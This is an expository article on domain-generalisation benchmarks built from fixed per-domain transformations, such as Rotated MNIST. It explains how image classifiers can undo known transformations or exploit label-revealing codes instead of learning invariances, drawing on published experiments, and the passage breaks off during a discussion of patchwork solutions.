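# Domain-specific shortcuts in benchmarks with a fixed transformation per domain

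## What is a benchmark with a fixed transformation per domain?

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits that researchers have used for decades to test image classifiers. Suppose a researcher sorts these images into six groups, or domains, and rotates each group by a different angle (0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees). She trains a neural network on five of the groups and tests it on the sixth. A network that names the digits correctly at the new angle may have learned features that identify each digit at any angle. Or it may have learned something narrower, such as how to recognise each of the five training angles and turn the image back before reading it. Researchers use the test to find out which of these a network has learned, but a good score does not always show this.

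Many other benchmarks have the same form. Their makers choose a few operations, such as rotating the image by 30 degrees, inverting its brightness or giving each class a set colour, and apply one identically to every image in a group. An operation like this, which involves no randomness, is a fixed transformation.

### Terms and notation

A domain, which some papers call an "environment", is a group of examples produced under the same conditions. In these benchmarks, all examples in a domain undergo the same transformation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) formally defines a domain as a dataset whose examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution over images and labels.

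Domain generalisation means training on several domains and testing on a domain that the network never saw. It is stricter than domain adaptation, in which the network may also train on unlabelled images from the test domain. Without any information about the test domain, a learner can succeed only if some relation holds in both the training domains and the new one. A relation that holds in every domain is called an invariant mechanism. For rotated digits, it is the relation between a digit's shape and its label. Whether an invariant mechanism exists depends on the range of transformations. The benchmark's rotations stop at 75 degrees. If they reached 180 degrees, a 6 would turn into a 9, and shape would no longer determine the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wondered whether truly rotation-invariant features that tell the digits apart exist, and whether a neural network could express them.

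A shortcut is a rule that works on the training domains but fails when conditions change. In photographs, shortcuts usually rely on textures and backgrounds. For example, a classifier may identify an animal from the landscape behind it.

The plainest way to train on several domains is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It pools the $n$ training examples from all the training domains and looks for the classifier $f$ with the lowest average loss,

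$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on a single example. Domains do not appear in this formula. If a shortcut and the invariant mechanism give the same answers on the training images, they have the same loss, and ERM has no reason to prefer either.

Researchers usually score a method with leave-one-domain-out testing. They train on all domains but one, measure accuracy on the hidden domain, and repeat this for each domain, so six angles require six rounds. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is a separate procedure for choosing settings such as the learning rate. If the 0-degree domain is hidden for the final test, researchers train five models with each candidate set of settings, leaving a different one of the five remaining angles out of each model's training data. They average the models' accuracies on the left-out angles and choose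 the settings with the best average, without using the 0-degree images. They then retrain on all five angles with those settings.

The notation is short. Let $u$ be the base image, the digit before anyone has transformed it, and let $y$ be its label. Let $e$ be the domain and $T_e$ the transformation that belongs to it. The network receives the observed image

$$x = T_e(u).$$

For rotated digits, $T_e$ rotates the image by an angle $\theta_e$. To move an image from domain $e$ to domain $e'$, one reverses $T_e$ and applies $T_{e'}$, which here means rotating the image by $\theta_{e'}-\theta_e$. Nguyen, Gal and colleagues (2021) base their theory on such maps in *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations*. They assume that an invertible, differentiable function connects every pair of domains, and that each class is equally common in every domain. They prove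 that the second assumption is necessary and sufficient for a representation to exist that has the same distribution in every domain and predicts the label in the same way in every domain.

Rotated digits nearly meet both assumptions. When software rotates an image by 15 degrees, it has to estimate values between the original pixels, so rotating the image back gives a slightly blurred but recognisable digit. If the benchmark's maker divides the images evenly among the angles, 3s are about as common at 30 degrees as at 60.

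Benchmarks made from found pictures are much less regular. PACS, a widely used one, has four domains: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Each domain has its own pictures, so a photograph of a dog and a sketch of one do not come from the same base image. Class frequencies also differ between domains. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) measures this difference for pairs of PACS domains by total variation, a distance that is 0 for identical frequencies and at most 1, and reports values from 0.11 to 0.37. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) treats fixed rotations as the classic case in which researchers know the transformation in advance, but adds that in the vast majority of practical settings they do not know it and could not write it down concisely. The equation $x = T_e(u)$ therefore describes a special kind of benchmark rather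 than how data change in general.

### Three designs

Benchmarks that transform base images differ in what the transformation depends on, and the difference decides which shortcuts are open to a network.

In the label-blind design, $x = T_e(u)$, every image in a domain undergoes the same operation whatever its class. Rotated digits are the standard example. The angle carries no information about the label, so knowing that an image is rotated by 45 degrees does not help anyone guess whether it shows a 3 or a 7. A network can, however, undo the transformation by recognising which of the known operations was applied and reversing it, either in the pixels or in its internal features.

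A transformation chosen at random is still fixed if the choice happens only once per domain. For example, the "fixed rotation" class in AImageLab's *Source code for datasets.transforms.rotation* draws a random angle between 0 and 180 degrees when a program creates an object of that class. The object stores the angle and rotates every image by that amount.

In the label-dependent design, $x = T_e(u, y)$, the operation is still fixed within a domain but varies with the class. Suppose one training domain paints every 3 red and every 7 green, and another paints every 3 blue and every 7 yellow. The colour is a label code, a feature added by the transformation that identifies the class by a rule that differs between domains. A network can score perfectly on both domains by memorising the four colours and ignoring shape. If a test domain paints the 3s green and the 7s red, that network will misclassify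 every image.

The best-known relative of this design, Colored MNIST, ties colour to the label only with a certain probability, so each image also depends on chance. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines the two designs in Rotated-Colored MNIST, where each domain has its own rotation angle and its own probability of flipping the colour. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A network trained on it could make errors by relying on the angle, the colour or both.

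In the random design, $x = T(u, r)$, the computer draws a new value of $r$ for every image. For example, impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values in a different pattern for each image, so memorising one pattern would not help a network on the next image. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.mnistc* lists impulse noise among the corruptions in MNIST-C, a damaged version of MNIST. Random changes are also commonly used in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used random crops, flips and colour changes for their photographic datasets, and they describe such augmentation as a way of removing features, since the network can no longer rely on whatever the random changes disturb.

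The same operation can appear in either a fixed or a random design. Rotation belongs to the fixed, label-blind design when the benchmark rotates every image in a domain by 30 degrees, and to the random design when it rotates each image by its own angle, drawn from between 0 and 75 degrees. A network could still undo the random rotations by estimating each angle and turning the image back, but it would then have a skill that works across the whole range of angles rather than for only five cases.

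### The rotated digits of 2015

The rotated-digit benchmark, MNIST-r, began as a small proof of principle in *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders*. Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues (2015) randomly picked 100 digits from each of the ten classes in the MNIST training set and shrank these 1,000 images to 16 by 16 pixels to save computation. These images served as the 0-degree view. The researchers then rotated the same images counterclockwise in 15-degree steps to make five more views. For a companion set, MNIST-s, they rescaled the digits by factors of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 instead of rotating them.

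Having each digit at all six angles suited the method Ghifary and colleagues wanted to test. An autoencoder is a network that turns an image into a set of features and rebuilds the image from them. A denoising autoencoder gets a copy with random noise added and has to rebuild the clean original, which pushes it towards features that the noise changes little. Ghifary and colleagues replaced this random transformation with a few fixed changes of angle. Given a digit at one training angle, their network had to rebuild it at all five. That makes 25 tasks, of which five rebuild the image at its own angle and 20 convert it to another. To score the features, they trained a linear classifier on them and tested it on the hidden angle.

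They also looked at the filters in the network's first layer. These filters tended to capture the rotation, while those of ordinary and denoising autoencoders resembled detectors for blobs and strokes. They suggested that this might be why their features carried over better to new views. That may be right, but a network that encodes rotation could use it either to disregard the angle or to recognise the particular angles it trained on, and pictures of the filters do not show which.

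According to a footnote in the same work, the 0-degree view is not exactly at 0 degrees, because people's handwriting already varies in its slant. Each image in the 30-degree domain is turned by 30 degrees, but the digit's tilt on the page is only roughly 30 degrees. A strongly slanted digit in the 15-degree domain can look much like an upright writer's digit in the 30-degree domain, so images from the two domains overlap even though the transformations are distinct.

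### The DomainBed version

Most later work uses a larger version from DomainBed, the software testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare domain-generalisation methods under equal conditions. DomainBed includes seven multi-domain image datasets, of which only Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST have artificially created domains.

DomainBed keeps the six angles but merges MNIST's original training and test images and divides all 70,000 among the angles as evenly as possible, with 11,667 images at four angles and 11,666 at the other two. Each handwritten digit therefore appears at only one angle. The images keep their full size of 28 by 28 pixels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz dropped the shared set of 1,000 digits because they regarded using the same digits in training and testing as a leak of test data, and because they thought such a small training set made the task unrealistically hard.

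They also trained without data augmentation on both MNIST benchmarks, because a researcher who knows that the hidden domain differs by a rotation could add rotated copies to the training set and so train the network on the transformation being tested. Under these rules, ERM averaged 98.0% on the hidden angles, which is compatible with several explanations of what the network had learned.

The name "Rotated MNIST" is used for different tests. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) divides the 70,000 images among the same six angles but trains with labels from the upright domain alone, and uses each of the other angles in turn as the target for domain adaptation. Continuum's *DomainBed* documentation, written for research on learning tasks one after another, presents each domain as a new task and by default uses the same domains for training and testing. A high score in that setup shows that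 the network handles angles it has trained on, but gives little evidence about how it handles new ones.

### Why researchers use these benchmarks, and why networks can exploit them

The main advantage of such a benchmark is that the researcher knows what causes the shift. If accuracy drops from photographs to sketches, the cause could be line width, missing colour, backgrounds, class frequencies or the habits of the people who drew the sketches. The only systematic difference between images rotated by 60 degrees and images rotated by 75 degrees is the angle. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* calls its rotated and coloured digits a "controlled diagnostic" because the angle and the strength of the colour cue are known by construction, so a researcher can check whether a method has kept the information about shape.

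The same control lets researchers vary one thing at a time. The 2026 construction has separate step sizes for the angles and the colour probabilities, and it can split the data into more domains without changing the total amount of training data. Researchers don't have to collect or label new pictures. The networks are also small. DomainBed uses a modest convolutional network for its digits and the much larger ResNet-50 for its photographs. Anyone with the angles, the code and the random seed can rebuild the benchmark exactly.

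These benchmarks are exploitable because they use only a few transformations, each of them constant. In DomainBed's version, a network trains on about 9,300 images at each of five angles (DomainBed sets aside a fifth of every domain for choosing settings) and on none at other angles, such as 20 or 52 degrees. The angle is never given as an input, but it can be detected from the pixels. Other transformations are even easier to detect. A single corner pixel is usually enough to reveal inverted brightness, because MNIST's black background has become white. The network therefore has plenty of data to learn each transformation separately, and nothing in the training set penalises it for treating the five angles as unrelated cases.

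## How can a network undo the transformation instead of learning an invariance?

A network that trains on digits at five fixed angles can score well in three steps. It infers from the image which of the five rotations the digit has undergone, applies the stored inverse of that rotation, and classifies the restored, upright digit. In symbols,

$$f(x)=c\big(T_{\hat e(x)}^{-1}(x)\big),$$

where $\hat e(x)$ is the domain inferred from the image $x$, $T_{\hat e(x)}^{-1}$ is the inverse of that domain's transformation, and $c$ is a classifier for base images. If $x$ is a 7 rotated by 45 degrees, the inverse turns it back by 45 degrees, and $c$ only has to recognise an upright 7. This applies to label-blind transformations, since a label code would give the network an easier way to score well.

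Some researchers build this sequence on purpose and call it canonicalisation. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes a function $h$ that finds, for each image, the transformation that brings it to a standard version. The standard version must come out the same whatever happened to the image beforehand:

$$h(t(x))\big(t(x)\big)=h(x)(x)\quad\text{for every transformation } t \text{ in the chosen set.}$$

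If the set contains every rotation, undoing the rotation gives genuine invariance. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) gives the condition for this. The estimate of the transformation must be equivariant, so turning an image by a further 15 degrees must raise the estimated angle by exactly 15 degrees. Any classifier that follows such an estimator gives the same answer at every angle. A list of five stored angles that ends at 75 degrees fails the condition, because the estimate stays at 75 when a digit turns from 75 to 90 degrees.

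### Undoing in the pixels and in the features

A network can undo the transformation by applying its inverse to the image itself. *Explicit Domain Adaptation with Loosely Coupled Samples* (Scheel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) adapted a classifier trained on upright digits to digits rotated by 180 degrees. A small "converter" network, placed in front of the classifier, computed a 3-by-3 transformation matrix for each image and moved the pixels accordingly. Most of the classifier stayed frozen. Every image the converter received was upside down, so it did not have to infer which domain an image came from.

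Wang, He and Katabi (2020), in *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation*, avoided the inference step in another way. Their encoder receives each digit with its true angle, and a spatial transformer module rotates the image before the remaining layers process it. A baseline with the same architecture, trained only on digits rotated by 0 to 45 degrees, averaged 48.1% accuracy on angles from 45 to 360 degrees. Their full method, which also trains on unlabelled images from those angles, reached 85.7%. So a network that receives the correct angle and can rotate images may still not learn the right inverse for angles outside its training range.

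A network can also reverse a transformation in its internal features, without ever producing an upright image. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of features that enters the final layer, and suppose that the rotation of domain $e$ multiplies this vector by an invertible matrix $A_e$, so that $\phi(T_e(u))=A_e\,\phi(u)$. If a final layer with weights $W$ works for upright digits, then

$$W A_e^{-1}\phi(x)=W_e\,\phi(x),\qquad W_e=WA_e^{-1},$$

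works for domain $e$. The right-hand side is simply a separate final layer for each domain. A network with separate weights for each training angle may therefore be undoing the rotation, although separate weights can also arise without any common $W$ behind them.

Mancini, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2018) deliberately built a network of roughly this form in *Best sources forward*. One branch estimates the probability $w_j(x)$ that an image $x$ comes from training domain $j$. Each domain has its own classifier $f_j$, which shares all but its last layers with the others. The network outputs the weighted sum $\sum_j w_j(x)f_j(x)$. After training on domain labels, the first branch tended to assign digits rotated by a held-out angle to the closest training angles.

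### Why training can lead there

Ordinary training gives the network no domain labels, but the undoing solution can still be the best one available. Shankar, Piratla and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training*, write the probability of a label as a sum over the domains from which an image might have come:

$$\Pr(y\mid x)=\sum_{e}\Pr(y\mid x,e)\,\Pr(e\mid x).$$

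With a reversible, label-blind transformation, the image and the domain together determine the base image $u=T_e^{-1}(x)$. If the benchmark's maker also assigned base images to domains at random, the domain gives no further information about the label once $u$ is known, so $\Pr(y\mid x,e)=\Pr(y\mid u)$. If the image also identifies its domain with certainty, the sum reduces to one term, $\Pr(y\mid u)$ for the restored image. When $c$ returns these probabilities, no classifier can do better on the training domains.

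Shankar and colleagues also note that the label is often much easier to learn for one known domain than for all domains together, so training can settle on an "easy" solution with a separate classifier for each training domain.

### What the solution needs

A network can undo a transformation exactly only if the transformation is reversible. Inverting an image $u$ with brightness from 0 to 1 gives $x=1-u$, and a second inversion restores $u$. If the benchmark instead adds new random noise $r$ to each image, so that $x=u+r$, a network that identifies the domain as "noisy" still cannot recover $r$, because many base images could have produced the same $x$. It can only estimate a likely $u$. If every image in the domain gets the same added noise, the network can learn the pattern and subtract it, provided that values that became too dark or too bright were not cut off. Fixed impulse noise replaces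 pixel values, so even a network that has learned which pixels are replaced has to estimate their original values from the neighbouring ones.

To undo the transformation, a network must also be able to tell from a single image which domain it came from. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) gives a circle as the extreme case. Every rotation leaves it unchanged, so no estimate of its angle can change with the rotation, and no equivariant canonicaliser exists for it. A round handwritten 0 looks much the same at 15 degrees as at 60, so a network has little basis for choosing between the two angles.

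For classification, though, this failure is mostly harmless. If a 0 looks the same at every angle, applying the wrong inverse still produces a 0. The same work therefore relaxes the condition to require equivariance only for images without such symmetry, and shows that the result is still invariant.

An ambiguous angle hurts classification when rotated digits from two different classes produce the same image, so that $T_e(u)=T_{e'}(u')$ but the labels of $u$ and $u'$ differ. *Domain Transformer* (Schneider, 2021) gives the example of a rotated 1 that looks like a 7. An invariant network would have the same problem, because the image doesn't determine which digit it is.

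### Why training scores cannot detect it

Let $g$ be an invariant classifier, so that $g(T(u))=g(u)$ for every base image $u$ and every transformation $T$ in the range of interest, including transformations absent from training. Let $c$ be a classifier that agrees with $g$ on base images but may give any answer at all on other images. Suppose that the undoing network $f$ infers the domain correctly for every image from the training domains. Then for any training domain $e$ and any base image $u$,

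$$f(T_e(u))=c\big(T_e^{-1}(T_e(u))\big)=c(u)=g(u)=g(T_e(u)).$$

The two networks give identical outputs, so they have the same training loss under any loss function. Their outputs also match for base images that neither network has trained on, so they have the same accuracy on new images from the training domains. DomainBed's validation images come from these domains, so researchers can't use them to tell the two networks apart.

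In practice, the equality is approximate. Restored digits are slightly blurred, and $c$ has to tolerate the blur. The network may also infer some domains wrongly. If it does so for a share $\delta$ of the images, the outputs can differ only on those images, so the two accuracies differ by at most $\delta$. With one wrong inference in 200 images, the gap is at most half a percentage point, and it will be smaller if some of the wrong inferences are on round 0s.

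The proof is about scores, so it does not establish which of the two solutions training will find. That depends on the network's architecture, the training procedure and the number of domains. A researcher who has only scores from the training domains cannot tell which solution the network learned.

### An illustration with the nearest inverse

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a network has stored inverses for 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, and uses the one whose angle is nearest to that of the digit. If the digit's true angle is $\theta$ and the stored angles are $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$, the restored digit is off by

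$$r(\theta)=\min_k|\theta-\theta_k|,$$

with differences measured the short way round the circle. A digit at 90 degrees comes back by 75 degrees and is left 15 degrees off. One at 180 degrees also comes back by 75 degrees and is left 105 degrees off, so it lies further over than if it were on its side.

The same rule can be applied to leave-one-domain-out tests by removing the hidden angle's inverse from the list.

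| Stored angles (degrees) | Digit's angle | Angle of the inverse used | Remaining error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0, 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 | 52 | 45 | 7 |
| 0, 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| 0, 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 | 180 | 75 | 105 |
| 0, 15, 30, 60, 75 | 45 | 30 or 60 | 15 |
| 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 | 75 | 60 | 15 |

A network that undoes the rotation is off by 15 degrees at each hidden angle, whether that angle lies in the middle of the range or at an end. Handwriting naturally slants, so a classifier for upright digits was trained on some tilted ones and may correctly classify a digit that is 15 degrees off. A high score at the hidden angle therefore doesn't rule out that the network is undoing the rotation. Such a network should fail on most digits rotated by 180 degrees.

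The rule also predicts roughly equal accuracy for a hidden middle angle and a hidden end angle, if the classifier handles left and right tilts equally well. The rule is too simple to describe real networks, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 99.1% accuracy for ERM at a hidden 45 degrees, but 95.6% at 0 and 96.7% at 75.

One possible reason networks do worse on new angles at the ends of the range is that they blend the inverses of neighbouring angles. Shankar and colleagues trained a network to classify rotated digits by domain, treating the angles as unrelated categories, and then plotted its internal features. The features of digits at 45 degrees fell between those of digits at 30 and 60 degrees. A network with features like these could place a new angle between two familiar ones and apply an inverse that is nearly right. A new angle at either end of the range has a familiar angle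 on only one side. However, a network that had learned an imperfect invariance could also do worse at the ends, so the gap does not show which mechanism the network uses.

### An autoencoder that learns the mappings on purpose

The multi-task autoencoder of Ghifary and colleagues, whose 25 conversion tasks the previous section introduced, is explicitly trained to convert images between the training domains. It has one encoder for all $M$ training domains and a separate decoder for each. The encoder turns an image $x$ into features $h=\sigma_{\text{enc}}(W^{\top}x)$, and the decoder for domain $l$ produces the image $\sigma_{\text{dec}}(V^{(l)\top}h)$. $W$ and $V^{(l)}$ are weight matrices, and $\sigma_{\text{enc}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{dec}}$ are simple nonlinear functions applied to each number separately.

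Let $x_i^k$ be the version of digit $i$ in domain $k$. For $n$ digits, each available in all $M$ domains, training minimises

$$\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\Big(\sigma_{\text{dec}}\big(V^{(l)\top}\sigma_{\text{enc}}(W^{\top}x_i^k)\big),\,x_i^l\Big)+\eta\big(\|W\|^2+\|V^{(l)}\|^2\big)\right].$$

$\mathcal L$ measures the difference between the output and the target image, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The sums over $k$ and $l$ cover all $M\times M$ pairs of input and output domains. Each decoder outputs one fixed angle, but the network receives no label for the input angle. The decoder for 0 degrees has to produce an upright digit from every training angle, so it and the encoder together perform the first two steps of the undoing solution.

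This has a consequence for the features. Suppose that reconstruction is perfect and that $\sigma_{\text{dec}}$ never gives the same output for two different inputs, as is true of the common sigmoid function. Two versions of a digit, at angles $k$ and $k'$, must lead decoder $l$ to the same image, which requires

$$V^{(l)\top}\big(h(x_i^k)-h(x_i^{k'})\big)=0.$$

The part of the features that the decoders use is then the same at every training angle. The features may still vary with angle in directions that all the decoders ignore, and the objective has no term for angles outside training. The final linear classifier uses only $h$, so test accuracy depends on how the encoder handles an angle it was not trained on.

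Learning the mappings helped a little. Averaged over the six hidden angles, accuracy was 83.9% with features from an ordinary autoencoder and 85.7% with features from the multi-task version. But a contractive autoencoder, which has no mappings between domains and penalises features for changing with the input, reached 85.6%. The best result, 87.6%, came from combining the mappings with random noise on the input.

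Ghifary and colleagues also measured how many independent directions of change in the image affect the features. The version with mappings and noise had the fewest, which they took as partial evidence that it had found simple invariant features. The measurement does not show whether rotation is among the changes the features ignore.

### What "without object content" means

In a network that undoes transformations, the classifier still has to learn object content to solve the task, although the network can learn the inverse transformation without it.

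A network can learn to convert 15-degree digits into 45-degree ones by moving pixels, without identifying the digits, just as ordinary software can rotate any picture. The multi-task autoencoder's objective does not use class labels. On rotated digits, it trains on pairs of views of the same handwritten digit, so forming the pairs does not require labels either. For datasets without such views, Ghifary and colleagues pair images from the same class, which gives the network information about the classes.

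A network can match two domains well and still get the classes wrong. Schneider trained a Cycle-GAN to map between digits at 0 and 45 degrees. A Cycle-GAN learns to convert between two collections of unpaired images by making its output hard to distinguish from real examples. Schneider found that it commonly turned a digit of one class into a digit of another, and such an output can still look entirely typical of the 45-degree domain.

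The classifier $c$, however, has to distinguish an upright 3 from an upright 8, or it would do no better than chance. An undoing network learns the shapes of the classes in one frame of reference, while a network with a completely separate classifier for each angle has to learn them five times. Both learn about digits, but they may lack a rule that provides the inverse for 90 degrees after training on 15, 30 and 75.

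Applying a learned mapping repeatedly can sometimes provide such a rule. Schneider used his method's mapping from 0 to 45 degrees twice to generate labelled training digits for 90 degrees, and three times for 135 degrees, without any real images at those angles. The method's lower-quartile scores over 12 runs were 99.0% at 45 degrees, 78.4% at 90 and 42.4% at 135. A classifier trained only on upright digits scored 17.5% at 90 degrees, so the mapping carried over to a new angle, but its errors grew with each repetition.

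### Evidence from inside trained networks

There is little direct evidence that networks undo transformations. A convincing experiment would find a network's internal estimate of the angle, change it, and show that the network then misclassifies the digit as if it had rotated the image by the wrong amount. The closest existing experiments cover only some of these steps, mostly in networks trained on other data.

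There is good evidence that networks keep the information needed for the first step. In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) applied 30 transformations, including blurs, colour shifts and overlays, to ImageNet photographs and passed the results through six large pretrained networks. They then trained probes, small networks whose only input was the embedding (the vector of features a pretrained network produces), to name the transformation. With 31 possible answers, counting "unaltered", the probes were right 93% to 98% of the time. Accuracy was 93% even for SimCLR, which is trained to produce similar embeddings for differently blurred or recoloured copies of an image.

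Rashtchian and colleagues concluded that the robustness of these networks to changed images does not come from invariance. However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it to reverse anything. When they tested probes on kinds of transformation that were absent from the probes' training, many of the errors were altered images classified as unaltered. A network that undoes transformations would apply no inverse if it made the same mistake.

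In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) studied how networks use the image by training small fully connected networks on digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They left out the 9s to avoid confusion with the 6s. These networks reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for networks designed to be invariant to the four rotations.

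They then computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's answer, for the same digit in different orientations. They turned the maps back to a common orientation and measured their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity was 1.00 for the invariant networks and 0.17 for the ordinary ones. Moskalev and colleagues infer that the ordinary networks had learned a separate set of features for each orientation. The two kinds of network used very different mechanisms but were 0.6 percentage points apart in accuracy, which is a close practical counterpart of the proof about training scores.

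But the result is evidence against the network undoing the rotation in the pixels. If a network turned each image back and then used one classifier, the important pixels would turn with the digit. The maps would then coincide once turned back to a common orientation, giving a similarity of 1, as for a truly invariant network. A value of 0.17 fits separate classifiers for each orientation much better. When they gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, the ordinary networks' predictions quickly stopped agreeing across orientations, which also fits separate classifiers better. An inverse that works for any picture should have held up better, at least while the network could still recognise the orientation. Fully connected networks have no built-in notion of which pixels are neighbours, so convolutional networks, such as the one DomainBed uses for its digits, might behave differently.

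More recent evidence comes from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles, but included quick line doodles for only some of the classes. One model recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes but 1.7% from the remaining classes, which it had seen in every other style. When they removed all mention of style from the captions, the final embeddings of doodles and other images moved closer together, but accuracy on the remaining classes was only 0.7%.

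They then traced which neurons contributed most to each prediction. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with other styles than the other styles shared among themselves, and the connections between the neurons were also less alike (0.218 against 0.268 on a measure of similarity between networks). This suggests that the model processes doodles partly separately, even though the embeddings look aligned. But the low accuracy may also have arisen because some classes never appeared as doodles in training, which made the style itself evidence against those classes. Doodles are also not a fixed transformation of photographs, so the model had no exact inverse to learn.

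## What if the transformation also gives away the label?

A network that undoes a rotation still has to tell an upright 3 from an upright 8. If the transformation also adds a code for the label, the network can use that code and ignore the object's shape.

*Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues, 2021) builds two domains from MNIST in which the background reveals the label. Each digit class has its own shade of grey in one domain and its own texture in the other. A small convolutional network trained on the shaded digits classified only 16.4% of plain MNIST digits correctly, and one trained on the textured digits classified 14.8% correctly. Guessing would give about 10%. Training on both domains raised accuracy to 24%. Sivaprasad and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that training on several domains pushes a network towards the features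 they share. But the rise is small, and shape can have contributed little, since networks of this kind recognise plain digits almost perfectly when trained on them.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and its maker attaches two numbers, $s=(s_1,s_2)$, to every image. In domain $e$, an image of class $y$ receives the code $s=y\,c_e$, where $c_e$ is a fixed vector for that domain. If $c_A=(1,0)$, the two classes receive the codes $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ in domain A. If $c_B=(0,1)$, they receive $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ in domain B.

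The rule "answer with the sign of $s_1+s_2$" is right for every image in both domains, and it makes no use of the picture.

| Codes | Class +1 | Class −1 | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Domain A (training) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% |
| Domain B (training) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 100% |
| New domain with A's code reversed | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0% |
| A random one of the four codes for each image | any | any | 50% |

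A new domain could also have a random code that stays the same for all its images. The rule then scores either 100% or 0% on that domain, depending on the draw, and averages 50% over many such domains. A researcher with a single test domain could therefore see a perfect score from a network that ignores shape.

The trick also works for more than two domains. A linear rule, $\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot s)$, is right in every training domain if $w\cdot c_e>0$ for each domain $e$. If the vectors $c_e$ are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some $w$ gives $w\cdot c_e=1$ in every domain. In the example, $w=(1,1)$ does this. Random codes are practically certain to be linearly independent if there are no more domains than code dimensions.

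### The synthetic memorisation dataset

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, designed a dataset around this problem. Each example is a list of 34 numbers with one of two equally likely labels. Two of the numbers place a point on one of two interlaced spirals, and the spiral determines the label in every domain. This relationship is the invariant mechanism, and a network needs a highly curved boundary to capture it. To place a point, Parascandolo and colleagues draw a radius $r$ between 0.08 and 1, set the angle to $2\pi n r$ for a spiral with $n$ turns, and then shift the radius by up to 0.02 as noise.

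The other 32 numbers are a label code. Parascandolo and colleagues draw one random vector $c_e$ for each domain and attach $c_e$ to every example of one class and $-c_e$ to every example of the other. On these coordinates, each class forms a tight cluster in each domain, and the cluster's position changes between domains. The training set has 32 domains with 1,280 examples each. In the test set, every example has its own random code, unrelated to its label, so a network that relies on the codes gets about half the answers right.

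With 32 random codes in 32 dimensions, a perfect linear rule exists, as in the worked example. Parascandolo and colleagues point out that this rule looks good by the usual standards. Its boundary is flat with a wide margin, its weights are small, it is quick to learn, and it tolerates noise in the input. It also classifies new examples from the training domains perfectly.

Parascandolo and colleagues first tried fully connected networks with common regularisers: dropout, batch normalisation and two penalties on large weights. None did significantly better than chance on the test set. To save computation, they stopped a run if training accuracy exceeded 97% while test accuracy was below 60%, which may have cut off networks that would have learned the spirals later in training.

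Domain-adversarial training, which uses the domain labels, also stayed at chance. In this method, a second network learns to predict the domain from the first network's features, while the first network learns features that predict the class but not the domain. In the worked example, the feature $z=s_1+s_2$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other in both domains. If the classes are equally common, $z$ has the same distribution in A and B, so the second network can only guess. The first network can therefore meet its training goal with a feature that contains nothing about shape. Parascandolo and colleagues give the same diagnosis for the 32-domain version. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises features on which the best classifier differs between domains, did not reach perfect test accuracy either.

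The ordinary network first succeeded with 1,024 training domains, 32 times as many as in the main experiment. The linear shortcut should have stopped working much earlier. By Wendel's theorem, a classical result about random points, one linear rule fits the random codes of 64 domains in 32 dimensions with a probability of one half, and those of 128 domains with a probability below one in a million. After that, the networks may have memorised the codes with more complicated rules. Adding domains also added data. At 1,280 examples per domain, 1,024 domains supply about 1.3 million points on the spirals, compared with 40,960 in the main experiment, and the extra points would by themselves make the spirals easier to learn.

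### Patchwork solutions

Parascandolo and colleagues call a network's solution "patchwork" if it combines separate strategies for separate domains. They compare it to studying chess from two second-hand puzzle books, one with the winning moves marked by red arrows and the other with solutions written in by hand. A reader who learns to follow the arrows and the handwriting can solve all the other puzzles in both books, but won't know how to solve the puzzles in a third book.

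They measure the problem by asking how freely the parameters can change in one domain without any effect in another. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters and $L_e$ the loss in domain $e$. Let $N_e^{\epsilon}$ be the connected region around $\theta^*$ in which $L_e$ stays within $\epsilon$ of its value at $\theta^*$. The inconsistency of the solution is

$$\mathcal I^{\epsilon}(\theta^*)=\max_{e,e'}\ \max_{\theta\in N_e^{\epsilon}}\big|L_{e'}(\theta)-L_e(\theta)\big|.$$

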